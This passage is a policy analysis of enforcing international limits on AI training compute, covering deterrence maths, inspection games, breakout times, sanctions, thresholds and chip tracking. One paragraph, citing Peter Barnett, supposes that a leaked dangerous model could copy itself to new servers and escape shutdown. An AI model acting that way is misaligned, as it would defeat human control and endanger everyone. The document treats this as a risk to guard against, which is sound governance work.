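The penalty must therefore exceed (1 − p)/p times the gain. If the enforcer catches half of all breaches, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. The next table uses the earlier example of an inspectorate that can afford 4,700 random chip checks in each 90-day round. It shows what happens if the limit falls and the budget stays the same.

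| Size of forbidden run | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 26% | 2.8 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3% | 32 |

Outside declared facilities, p also falls, because smaller buildings are harder to find. An enforcer can take only so much from a violator, which limits how far harsher penalties can substitute for inspectors, even though writing a harsher law costs almost nothing.

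A company can't pay more than it owns, so a 3% chance of detection deters a company worth $1 billion only from breaches worth less than about $31 million. Governments can also imprison the people responsible. Scher and colleagues' draft requires national penalties severe enough to deter, and they suggest that countries consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Prison is a weaker threat to members of a criminal group who already risk long sentences for other crimes, and the police would have to identify them first. A powerful state may have even less to fear, because it can retaliate against anyone who tries to punish it.

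The gain, B, varies just as much. A company might expect profits, while a government might hope for military dominance. For someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, B is negative and no penalty is needed. An agreement's design can also reduce B. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's stability by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the AI race. It concludes that good verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a defector would struggle to build a large lead.

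False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the enforcer wrongly punishes an obedient actor with probability a, obeying is less attractive and the condition becomes (p − a)F > (1 − p)B. With a 3% chance of detection and a 1% chance of wrongful punishment, the penalty has to be about 49 times the gain instead of 32.

### What inspection games add

The deterrence condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors choose how often to inspect, and violators respond. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when it arose from work on arms control (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as soon and with as high a probability as possible.

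If everyone obeys, inspections seem to be a waste of money, but if inspectors stop visiting, violations become worthwhile. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random with particular probabilities. In the simplest version, inspectors visit with probability B/(B + F), where B is the gain from an undetected violation and F is the penalty for a detected one. This leaves the other side indifferent between obeying and cheating. The other side cheats with probability c/L, where c is the cost of an inspection and L is the loss that inspectors avoid by catching a violation. In this equilibrium, a bigger penalty reduces inspections without changing the violation rate, while cheaper inspections reduce violations.

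An inspectorate can escape this result by committing in advance to visit slightly more often than B/(B + F), even when it has found nothing for years. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game with this kind of commitment, along with an older one in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods while the other side counts them. Inspectors under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would also have a fixed number of visits, since it allows at most 20 surprise "challenge" inspections a year in any one country unless the agreement's Executive Council changes the number. A government that had counted 20 by September could start a 90-day run with little fear of another inspection.

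Very few models have more than one party under inspection, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). One exception divides a fixed amount of inspection between two independent parties. The number of parties matters because inspections spread over too many of them deter nobody. Suppose the penalty for a violation is three times the gain, so a 25% chance of inspection is enough to deter. An inspectorate that can make 100 visits a year can then deter up to 400 actors. If a lower threshold raises the number of capable actors to 1,000 and the inspectorate treats them all alike, each faces only a 10% chance, which deters none of them. It would do better to keep the 25% chance for the 400 it worries about most, but the other 600 would soon realise that they were not being inspected.

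### Rivals, races and trust

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar condition to two countries that agree to pause AI development. In its illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 from an open race. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it resumes development and an open race follows. Compared with mutual restraint, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so the chance of detection must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%, to deter it.

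That figure is encouragingly low, but it applies only to countries that calculate this way. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example is more than three times as much as either country would pay for. The monitoring they would pay for at the start of the pause gives at most a 49% chance of detection. Deterring rational governments is therefore not enough if a single breach could defeat the agreement.

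Threats also have to be credible. When an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe in Gan's model, the leading country would rather keep waiting than answer a violation by racing, so its threat to race deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

Gan's game has only two players, and its penalty, resuming the race, wouldn't work well with many more. It punishes everyone, and a coalition would be unlikely to abandon its agreement because one company broke it. Gan cites the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane for the view that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. With many capable actors, the enforcer needs penalties that fall only on the violator.

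*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about verification, arguing that it need not be perfect because states need less trust as cooperation becomes more valuable to them. This argument is strongest for a few governments that understand the dangers in the same way. It also assumes that a superintelligence project would need massive data centres that other countries could easily see, which becomes less true as the threshold falls.

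Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suggests that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. He doubts that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is holding back, rushing therefore adds 40 percentage points to your own risk of extinction.

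In a stag hunt, trust weakens as more players join. Suppose the risk of extinction is 55% if you and a rival both rush, and that you care only about avoiding extinction. Holding back is then better if you think your rival is more than 11% likely to hold back too. With many rivals, any one of whom could rush, the chance that all of them hold back must exceed that threshold. If each is 95% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance falls below the threshold once there are 43 rivals. Carlsmith adds that at least one actor may not believe in the danger and would rush whatever the others did.

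Formal models of AI races describe what such actors might do if an agreement collapsed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which any number of competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning, so its rivals cut theirs too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people act in a simplified race at different levels of risk, and found that they took the unsafe option when they fell behind. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but if they behave similarly, even a rumour that one country was cheating could lead others to cheat, producing a cluster of breaches like the one in the crisis-year example.

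### Letting governments police their own firms

If each government answers for everyone on its territory, there are at most about 200 parties to deter, however many companies become able to violate the limit. Each government then deals with its own firms, universities and criminals.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, while tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Policing all of these people centrally would be unmanageable, so their draft tells each country to have a domestic agency stay in contact with researchers and punish forbidden research. It also makes each country responsible for its share of a cross-border project, such as one where a company in one country employs someone in a second country who operates chips in a third.

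National governments have courts, police and tax records, which an international agency lacks. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about national enforcement. He argues that governments usually deter people well when they outlaw something and seriously try to enforce the law, and that they already ban some dangerous research. International enforcement seems much harder to him because no body has comparable authority over states.

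Delegating enforcement to national governments works only as well as the weakest governments allow. Suppose there are 1,000 capable firms, and good national policing cuts each one's yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of at least one breach a year is then about 10%. If 50 of the firms are in countries with no effective policing and keep their 1% chance, it rises to about 45%. A weak state may also lack the staff to find out what its companies are doing. Some states already miss the deadline for their chemical weapons declarations, and filling one in is much easier than inspecting data centres.

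Money and training could help a weak government enforce the limit, but not an unwilling one, which might tolerate violations because it wants a successful AI industry. Punishing governments for their companies' violations gives them a reason to enforce the rules, but also a reason to cover up any violations they discover. An agreement could reduce the temptation to cover them up by being more lenient with governments that report their own companies.

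A complicit government is the hardest case, because it controls the police, the electricity records and perhaps potential informants. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China was building no new data centres, but would find it much harder to rule out a secret, state-approved project using chips that had escaped monitoring. Baker and colleagues therefore count a verification method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to hide a violation.

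Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China each run an independent verification effort with full access to the agreement's data. A country would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, but every challenge inspection would need a consensus of the Executive Council, on which both countries would sit. Each could block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

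### Whether the United States and China could restrain everyone else

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade nearly all other states to join, and suppress dangerous AI development in any that refused. They acknowledge that a deal between the two countries alone wouldn't last. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

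Coalition members could buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision, while countries outside would lose access to new chips and to the machines that make them. A few companies make these chips and machines, in places that depend heavily on good relations with the United States or China. Ten of the 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP are American or Chinese, and about 82% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the two countries. At a high threshold, the United States and China could do most of the enforcement at home.

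Other countries matter more when the threshold is low. If the remaining 18% share holds for the world's stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, they have about 3.6 million. That is enough for about 28 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^27 FLOP, or 28,000 of 10^24 FLOP. An embargo would stop these countries from buying more chips, but it wouldn't remove the ones they have.

Nuclear history only partly supports the coalition view. Most countries have agreed not to build nuclear weapons, but North Korea tested one in 2006 despite opposition from the United States and China. A coalition can tolerate one small nuclear power more easily than one state with an uncontrolled superintelligence. The coalition would also have to deal with private groups, which don't sign treaties and may not care about embargoes on the country they live in.

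Carlsmith notes that agreements range from fully voluntary to imposed by a single power on everyone else. The more a coalition imposes its rules, the less consent it needs, but the greater the risk of conflict. He also worries that a system strong enough to restrain every AI project would give whoever ran it a dangerous amount of power.

### Detection time and breakout time

Punishment comes too late if the violator already has the system that the agreement was meant to prevent. It might use that system to defend itself, or might have lost control of it. The relevant chance of detection is therefore the chance of detection before the end of the breakout. *Timely inspection and deterrence* builds this into an inspection game by setting a critical time within which inspectors must discover a violation. An agreement has to satisfy

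time to detect + time to decide + time to stop the project < breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this principle. It limited Iran's nuclear programme so that producing enough material for one bomb would take at least a year. Other governments expected to notice any attempt and respond within that time, so Iran could keep part of its programme.

A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same idea to AI, with a breakout time of at least two to three years. Negotiators would choose the permitted models and chips so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need that long to reach dangerous capabilities. The longer breakout time leaves room for error, because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment and better models speed up work on their successors. If a new algorithm leaked and shortened the breakout time, the authority could reduce the number of chips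 anyone may hold or ban the most capable permitted models.

This approach directly targets the time an enforcer needs to respond. But nobody can calculate the breakout time without knowing what a dangerous capability requires. A breakout time of two or three years may also be impossible to guarantee if AI systems can already do much of the research needed to build better ones. Countries might then have to delete existing models, and they couldn't delete every copy of an openly published one.

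The next table gives rough training times, assuming as before that each H100 delivers 10^15 useful FLOP/s. The times exclude preparation and failed attempts.

| Compute needed for a dangerous system | Time on 100,000 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 hours | 12 days |

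The middle column could describe a state that expels inspectors and takes over a declared data centre. The last column could describe a hidden cluster that draws about 1 MW. If the requirement is 10^24 FLOP, neither case leaves much time for diplomacy.

Scher and colleagues' draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself, then 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Executive Council has approved a visit. In those six days, 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 50 times the draft's limit. The draft also provides for on-site inspectors and chips the council can switch off remotely. These would help greatly at declared facilities if the switches worked against a government determined to disable them, but they would do nothing about hidden chips.

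Scher and colleagues considered destroying AI chips and the factories that make them, a more drastic option that might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because they think monitoring is feasible and existing AI services are valuable. That choice is easier to defend if dangerous capabilities require a lot of compute.

A fixed response time can also become too slow. In Gan's example, a country that starts cheating on the first day of a pause needs 12 months to catch up with its rival. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months because its stock of chips has grown. In that second case, an alarm ten months after the cheating began would meet a one-year standard like Iran's, but the cheater would already have caught up. Gan calculates that a country with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would catch up in only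 4.4 months, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

Shorter breakouts require proportionally faster detection. If algorithmic progress cuts the required compute to a third, a hidden cluster of a given size finishes in a third of the time. To keep the same chance of catching it in time, the enforcer must be three times as likely to find it in any given month.

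### Sanctions and force

Once an enforcer has found a violation, it has to impose the penalty it threatened. Scher and colleagues' draft begins with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips, trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, it allows countries to sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centre.

Sanctions work slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, nine years before the 2015 deal. A government could finish a forbidden training run long before sanctions hurt its economy. The threat of sanctions can still deter, but only if the violator expects other countries to keep them in place for years even though this hurts their own trade. Larger coalitions can impose more damaging sanctions, but they have more members who might stop enforcing them.

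Force can be much faster, and Scher and colleagues give several precedents. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iraq was bombed in 1998 after it failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas the most capable violators of a compute limit would include the United States and China.

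The risk of escalation accumulates like the risk of a breach. If each use of force had an independent 2% chance of starting a major war, ten uses would together have about an 18% chance. Carlsmith expects the threat of force to serve as a backstop even in a cooperative agreement, and suggests building approved data centres where other countries could easily destroy them. He is more sceptical of relying on mutual sabotage instead of an agreement, because sabotage would stop working if countries learned to defend their projects.

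A lower limit makes force less useful. Attackers are much more likely to know the location of a 100 MW data centre than of a container with 100 chips. If the container is in a country that cooperates, the police can easily seize it. If the country's government is protecting it, an attack might hit a building in the middle of a city on uncertain evidence. False alarms also become more common as the limit falls. In their draft, Scher and colleagues ask countries not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but a government that had lost a data centre to a false alarm would probably see the strike as one.

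## How long an agreement stays enforceable, and how its design can change that

Most enforcement measures get more expensive or less reliable as the compute needed for a dangerous training run falls, so an agreement stays enforceable for only a limited time unless something slows that fall. On the assumptions used below, if algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to a third each year, a dangerous run will fit in a facility that satellites and electricity records can't reliably find after about two years. Negotiators can lengthen that time, mainly by restricting AI research. They can also spend more at the start to spend less later. Whether any design could last for decades is disputed.

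### A timeline from an assumed starting point

Suppose that building a dangerous system now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to deteriorate sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then

years until it reaches a given size = ln(starting size ÷ given size) ÷ ln(g)

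| Yearly fall | Years to 10,000 H100s | Years to 1,000 | Years to 100 | Years to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 | 17.6 | 26 | 33 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The three faster rates are published estimates of algorithmic progress. The 1.3-fold rate is hypothetical, included to show what an agreement would gain by nearly stopping that progress.

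The starting requirement is also an assumption, but a moderate error in it matters less than an error in the rate of progress. If the true requirement were twice as high, detection would stay possible for less than eight months longer at threefold progress a year, and three months longer at 16-fold. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.3-fold would add 6.7 years. However, if the requirement were already close to 10,000 chips, there would be almost no time left at any rate of progress.

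An agreement stays enforceable for less time if violators train for longer or can hide more chips. A violator who trained for a year instead of 90 days would need only about 25,000 chips at the start, and fewer than 10,000 after ten months of threefold progress. If a determined operator could hide 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult but can't rule out, detection would be unreliable from the first day.

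Negotiations also take time. When MIRI chose its thresholds, it roughly imagined an agreement taking effect one to two years later. If governments needed two years from the start of this timeline and progress were threefold a year, they would have about five weeks left before the requirement fell to 10,000 chips. At the two faster rates, it would already be below that.

Once the requirement passes 10,000 chips, an agreement would lose its main way of finding chips that nobody had declared or reported. Inspectors could still watch declared chips, follow new ones from the factory and listen to informants. If very few chips had gone missing, that might be enough to sustain the agreement for years.

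One successful violation could also make the timeline irrelevant. Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. If the weights of a dangerous model escaped, an enforcer would immediately have to control clusters that small, which otherwise wouldn't be necessary for more than three years, even in the 16-fold row. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and operate without people, Barnett thinks that even shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses might not stop it.

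### What a low threshold buys

A lower legal limit stays below the compute required to build a dangerous system for longer, although it doesn't slow the fall in that requirement. If the requirement starts at 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP and falls threefold a year, it reaches a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 1.9 years. After that, someone could build a dangerous system legally. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would last about six years at the same rate, 3.7 years if the requirement falls sixfold a year, and 2.4 years if it falls 16-fold. Setting a low limit at the start therefore spares the parties several rounds of renegotiation.

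Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP mostly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. As MIRI explains, developers use scaling laws to estimate how much better a model will get at predicting text as they add compute. That improvement alone is a poor guide to what the model can do. The estimates are also based on fixed algorithms and data, and both are now improving quickly.

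MIRI also thinks existing models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI finds it plausible that AI systems could carry out frontier AI research by themselves within a couple of years. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore set the limit well below the compute used for today's leading models, although it doesn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

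MIRI acknowledges that its thresholds are still a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, isn't enough even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

MIRI decided not to give ease of monitoring much weight in the choice. It acknowledges that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on 10^24. It also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor groups of 16 H100s, the size at which its draft requires a monitored facility.

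That decision is easiest to defend in the first years. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would break the rules, but on the timeline's assumptions it would use less than 1/700 of the compute that a dangerous system needs. An enforcer could therefore miss some small violations without disaster and concentrate on finding large ones. Raising the legal limit to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the number of violations to look for, but a hidden project big enough to be dangerous would be just as hard to find. The defence weakens as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls towards the limit. After six years of threefold annual progress, even the smallest violation would be dangerous, and the 129 chips behind it would be far too few for satellites to pick out.

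A low limit still has drawbacks from the start. MIRI accepts that setting it too low would waste a huge amount of value. Inspectors must handle more declared runs and more false alarms, and if people believe that small violations go unpunished, they may take the rest of the agreement less seriously. Developers could also use small illegal runs to test new algorithms, which would make the requirement fall faster.

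The draft softens some of this by leaving room for exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and MIRI set the monitored threshold high enough that hobbyists shouldn't cross it by accident. But each exception creates work, because someone has to check, for example, that a declared medical model really is one.

How low the limit should be also depends on the agreement's purpose. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want to prevent any model better than today's, since even modest improvements could put people out of work. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems. It hopes these would take considerably more compute, but it doesn't know how much more, so it recommends staying below today's frontier.

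### Tying the threshold to the largest model

A regulator could instead define the threshold relative to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would reset the threshold every three months. It would cover any model trained during that period with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model that existed when the period began.

Kumar and Manning forecast a steady workload under such a rule, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 and 90% intervals that together run from 6 to 35. A narrower band, covering models within about a factor of three of the largest, would capture 6 to 8 a year. With a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, their median totals imply about 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The workload under the relative rule is only roughly steady, however. When they applied their method to past years,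 it gave a median of 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest for 2021, but the database contained 19.

The rule can very quickly stop covering a system with a given dangerous capability, although regulators would find the steady workload convenient. Suppose that the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is a tenth of that, 10^26 FLOP, and that training a dangerous system takes 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, and the compute needed to train the dangerous system falls threefold a year, the threshold exceeds the compute needed after about nine months. After two years, the threshold is 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 29 times what the dangerous system needs.

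Kumar and Manning say the choice depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold would make sense if more capable systems, kept under control, could contain the damage done by weaker ones. It makes much less sense for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the existence of a better model doesn't make that one harmless.

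A relative threshold also can't keep the workload steady if it is used as a ban. If nobody may train a model with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one, the largest never grows, and the threshold becomes a fixed number. As chips get cheaper, more actors can reach that number every year, so the workload grows. Kumar and Manning's figure of 14 to 16 models a year applies only to a rule that lets the frontier advance.

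Baker and colleagues make a similar choice in their work on verification. Their scope is thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they intend it to follow the frontier rather than stay tied to today's chips. An amount of compute that now takes an industrial facility may one day fit in consumer equipment, where verification would be impractically intrusive. Moving the scope with the frontier keeps verification practical, but it leaves out smaller uses, and they admit it isn't clear that a frontier model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous.

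A treaty could combine the two kinds of threshold by pairing a fixed prohibition with a reporting duty that moves with the frontier. The reporting duty would be relatively cheap to administer, and most of the enforcement cost would still come from the prohibition.

### Restricting research

An agreement gains the most time by slowing the fall in the requirement, and even partly successful restrictions help. If they halved the pace, so that the requirement fell threefold every two years instead of every year, it would take 4.2 years to reach 10,000 chips, twice as long.

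Peter Barnett expects that governments will need to restrict some research if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would ideally restrict only work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, so that people could keep improving systems that pose no catastrophic risk. The regime he describes would also restrict research on distributed training.

To help enforce these rules, MIRI expects inspectors to monitor the training runs that developers declare and compare the methods used with a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement. If a developer used a newer algorithm, inspectors would know that somebody had broken the rules. This check adds little to the cost of reviewing a run, but it can't detect research that someone uses only in secret.

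Barnett suggests finding the research itself by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. The cost depends almost entirely on how many people are tracked. If each of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies had two interviews a year, and one interviewer could conduct 200 a year, the work would need 50 interviewers. They would cost about €28 million a year at the IAEA's average of €550,000 per inspector. Tracking 10 million people with a basic technical knowledge of AI would need 100,000 interviewers and €55 billion a year.

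Barnett thinks the shorter list is roughly right, because relatively few people can currently advance the frontier. Their small number would also make it hard for a government to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) is much more pessimistic. It argues that algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale work, such as experiments in AI laboratories and ideas published online, so stopping it would probably take a global monitoring system and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

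Which of them is right depends on where useful discoveries come from. If they come mostly from large experiments, a compute limit already blocks part of the research, and interviewers wouldn't need to reach everyone with a laptop. But thousands of people could look for methods that work on small clusters, which are all that a violator needs.

Researchers can also move to a country that doesn't cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research programmes too. A government with no such programme would have trouble proving that it had none, and its rivals might start their own as a precaution.

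Restrictions on people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. MIRI notes that OpenAI plans to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the timeline starts in December 2026 and progress is threefold, March 2028 is about ten months before the requirement reaches 10,000 chips.

Successful restrictions would also leave the enforcer with less information. Researchers now estimate the rate of progress from published models and papers. If the remaining progress happened in secret, negotiators would have to decide when to lower the limit without knowing how fast the danger was growing.

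### Capping production and consolidating chips early

Research restrictions don't slow the growth in the number of chips, which makes it harder for inspectors to find a forbidden run among permitted work. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the agreement's Executive Council cap annual chip production. In the earlier sampling example, a growing stock of chips and a falling limit raised the number of inspections needed each year from 20,000 to about 6 million in three years. If a cap let factories make only enough chips to replace worn-out ones, the number would rise to 540,000 instead.

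A cap would also reduce the number of chips that can go missing. If a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents grew 2.25-fold in the first year, it would gain about 25 million. A tracking system that missed 0.1% of those would miss 25,000, nearly enough for two 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

A production cap would be very expensive. Without one, the stock would grow to about 230 million H100-equivalents in three years. The 210 million that factories wouldn't make under the cap would cost $6.5 trillion at the 2025 price of an H100, or about $2 trillion if computing performance per dollar kept rising 1.49-fold a year. Demand would probably be lower under an agreement that banned large training runs, so the real loss would be smaller. But the cap would reduce the number of inspectors needed by only around 5,600, saving €3 billion a year at the IAEA's average cost per inspector. Those savings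 alone can't justify a cap, so the case for one has to rest on the danger from lost chips, or on a belief that inspectors couldn't keep up at any budget.

Early consolidation is easier to justify on cost. Putting nearly all accelerators into large monitored sites makes the inspection budget almost independent of the limit over a wide range, and each year of delay means more accelerators to move. Owners outside China, other than the big cloud companies and the leading developers, now hold about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If their holdings grow 2.25-fold a year, they will reach 7.6 million in a year and 17 million in two. At an assumed $1,000 per H100-equivalent, moving them into monitored buildings would cost $3.4 billion now, $7.6 billion in a year and $17 billion in two. The cost would rise somewhat more slowly than this because each new chip holds more capacity.

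Governments could reduce that cost by acting before they agree on any limit. Peter Barnett recommends restricting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from cloud companies instead. Small buyers would keep most of the benefit, and the chips would stay in a few large buildings. He would also require the next generation of chips to work only if their location can be verified. He considers it much easier to track new chips than to find ones already sold, so every chip sold without these precautions makes later enforcement more expensive.

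Military chips are an obstacle because states may refuse to move them or let anyone count them. Barnett also warns that states might stockpile chips if they expect a ban. Long public negotiations could therefore increase the hidden capacity that inspectors would later have to find. This is a reason to start tracking chips before talks on a limit begin.

Consolidation also puts a great deal of computing power within reach of whichever government controls the buildings. If it expelled the inspectors, it could start a very large run the same day. Spreading the monitored sites among several countries would reduce that risk, but each site would need its own guards and inspectors.

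### Whether lasting enforcement is possible

An agreement that keeps a fixed level of capability out of reach has to cover more hardware every year that the compute needed for that capability falls. Some critics of a pause therefore expect its scope to widen indefinitely, from AI chips to ordinary servers and eventually to most software, because no sharp line separates AI from other useful programs. They add that international regulators have mostly had weak powers, so a body able to compel every state would be a major exception.

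The critics are right that enforcement would have to expand, since six years of threefold progress in the timeline bring the requirement down to about 100 chips. Their claim that nothing would stop the expansion is less certain. Research restrictions might slow it, and governments could at some point accept the greater risk rather than lower the limit further. Either choice would be unpleasant, but neither leads automatically to the regulation of all software.

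Matthew Barnett argues that enforcing an AI pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. His first reason is that countries would have a strong incentive to break it. Most governments would gain from eliminating tax havens, but they have failed to do so because a country that refuses to cooperate attracts so much money. A country that broke the pause could gain far more.

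Next, from an estimate of the computing done by the human brain, he infers that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. One H100 at the useful speed assumed earlier would take 32 years to do this, roughly the time a person takes to reach full adulthood and gain some experience. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of exactly 10^24 FLOP, so if Barnett's estimate is right, their limit would eventually allow the training of a human-level AI, which it is supposed to prevent.

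Finally, he doubts that a hardware ban would help for long. Even if it made computing 11 times as expensive, he expects ordinary hardware progress to cancel the increase within about a decade. At the recent rate of improvement, 1.49-fold a year, that would take six years. This assumes that hardware would keep improving as usual under a ban, which seems doubtful if the ban also eliminated much of the market for better chips.

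His comparison with tax havens is weaker than the rest of the argument. A tax haven doesn't expect its tax policy to destroy it, whereas a government that believed superintelligence would kill its citizens would have a strong reason not to allow its development. The comparison works for governments that don't believe this, and one of them might be enough to undermine an agreement.

He also thinks that a temporary pause could easily become permanent. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 turned into a complete phase-out. If AI companies had to prove a system safe before resuming, he thinks they probably couldn't do so for decades. Meanwhile, better hardware would accumulate, so lifting the ban could produce a sudden jump in capabilities, and fear of that jump would be another reason to keep the ban. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions with no fixed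 end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

He accepts that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. He based that judgement partly on how well GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality, so it needs testing against newer systems. His argument about enforcement doesn't depend on that judgement.

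Peter Barnett accepts much of the same picture but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if compute limits stop working once dangerous training becomes cheap enough, governments should act while it is still expensive. He doesn't expect a clear warning before governments pass the point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a system will be able to do before someone trains it.

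Barnett thinks governments could recover from AI companies gaining too much influence, but would find it difficult to reverse the spread of untracked chips. The release of a dangerous model and algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to undo. This suggests spending first on preventing the failures that can't be reversed. For now, his recommendations stop short of halting AI development. Governments would track chips, fund research on monitoring devices, require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities, and protect whistleblowers.

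Delay also increases political opposition to an agreement. Companies are investing on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint as they grow richer. The public may also come to depend on AI at work and at home. Barnett hopes to limit opposition by letting people keep using existing systems.

Acting early makes enforcement cheaper, but an oppressive authority could still use the same chip registries and location checks to hold on to power. To reduce that risk, Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to large-scale computing, using methods that keep models and data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The first safeguard is the hardest to keep as the requirement falls, because it rules out inspecting the small clusters that would most concern an enforcer.

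An agreement might still be worth having if it lasted only a few years. Suppose governments refuse to pursue clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips. In the timeline, they would have 4.2 years at threefold progress, or 2.6 at sixfold, before a dangerous run needed fewer chips than that. They could spend the time on safety research and on defences that would stay useful afterwards, such as more secure computer systems and better protection against engineered diseases. These defences would do more against the misuse of moderately dangerous systems than against a superintelligence. Matthew Barnett agrees that more time for safety research is valuable, although he expects each extra year to help less than the one before.

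Even a short agreement needs preparation. The secure processors described earlier would take two to three years to develop and install, so they might not be ready before a dangerous run needs only 10,000 chips, which takes 2.1 years at threefold progress. Baker and colleagues think that research done now will determine whether governments have "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" when they want to verify an agreement. They also note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to unusually fast international cooperation. An AI crisis might build political will just as quickly, but it couldn't speed up the manufacture of monitoring equipment as much.

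### What governments have agreed so far

No agreement that the United States and China had announced by late November 2026 limits training compute. Their talks are still the most relevant, because an agreement of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would have to start with those two countries. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers legal duties for developers but doesn't forbid training above it.

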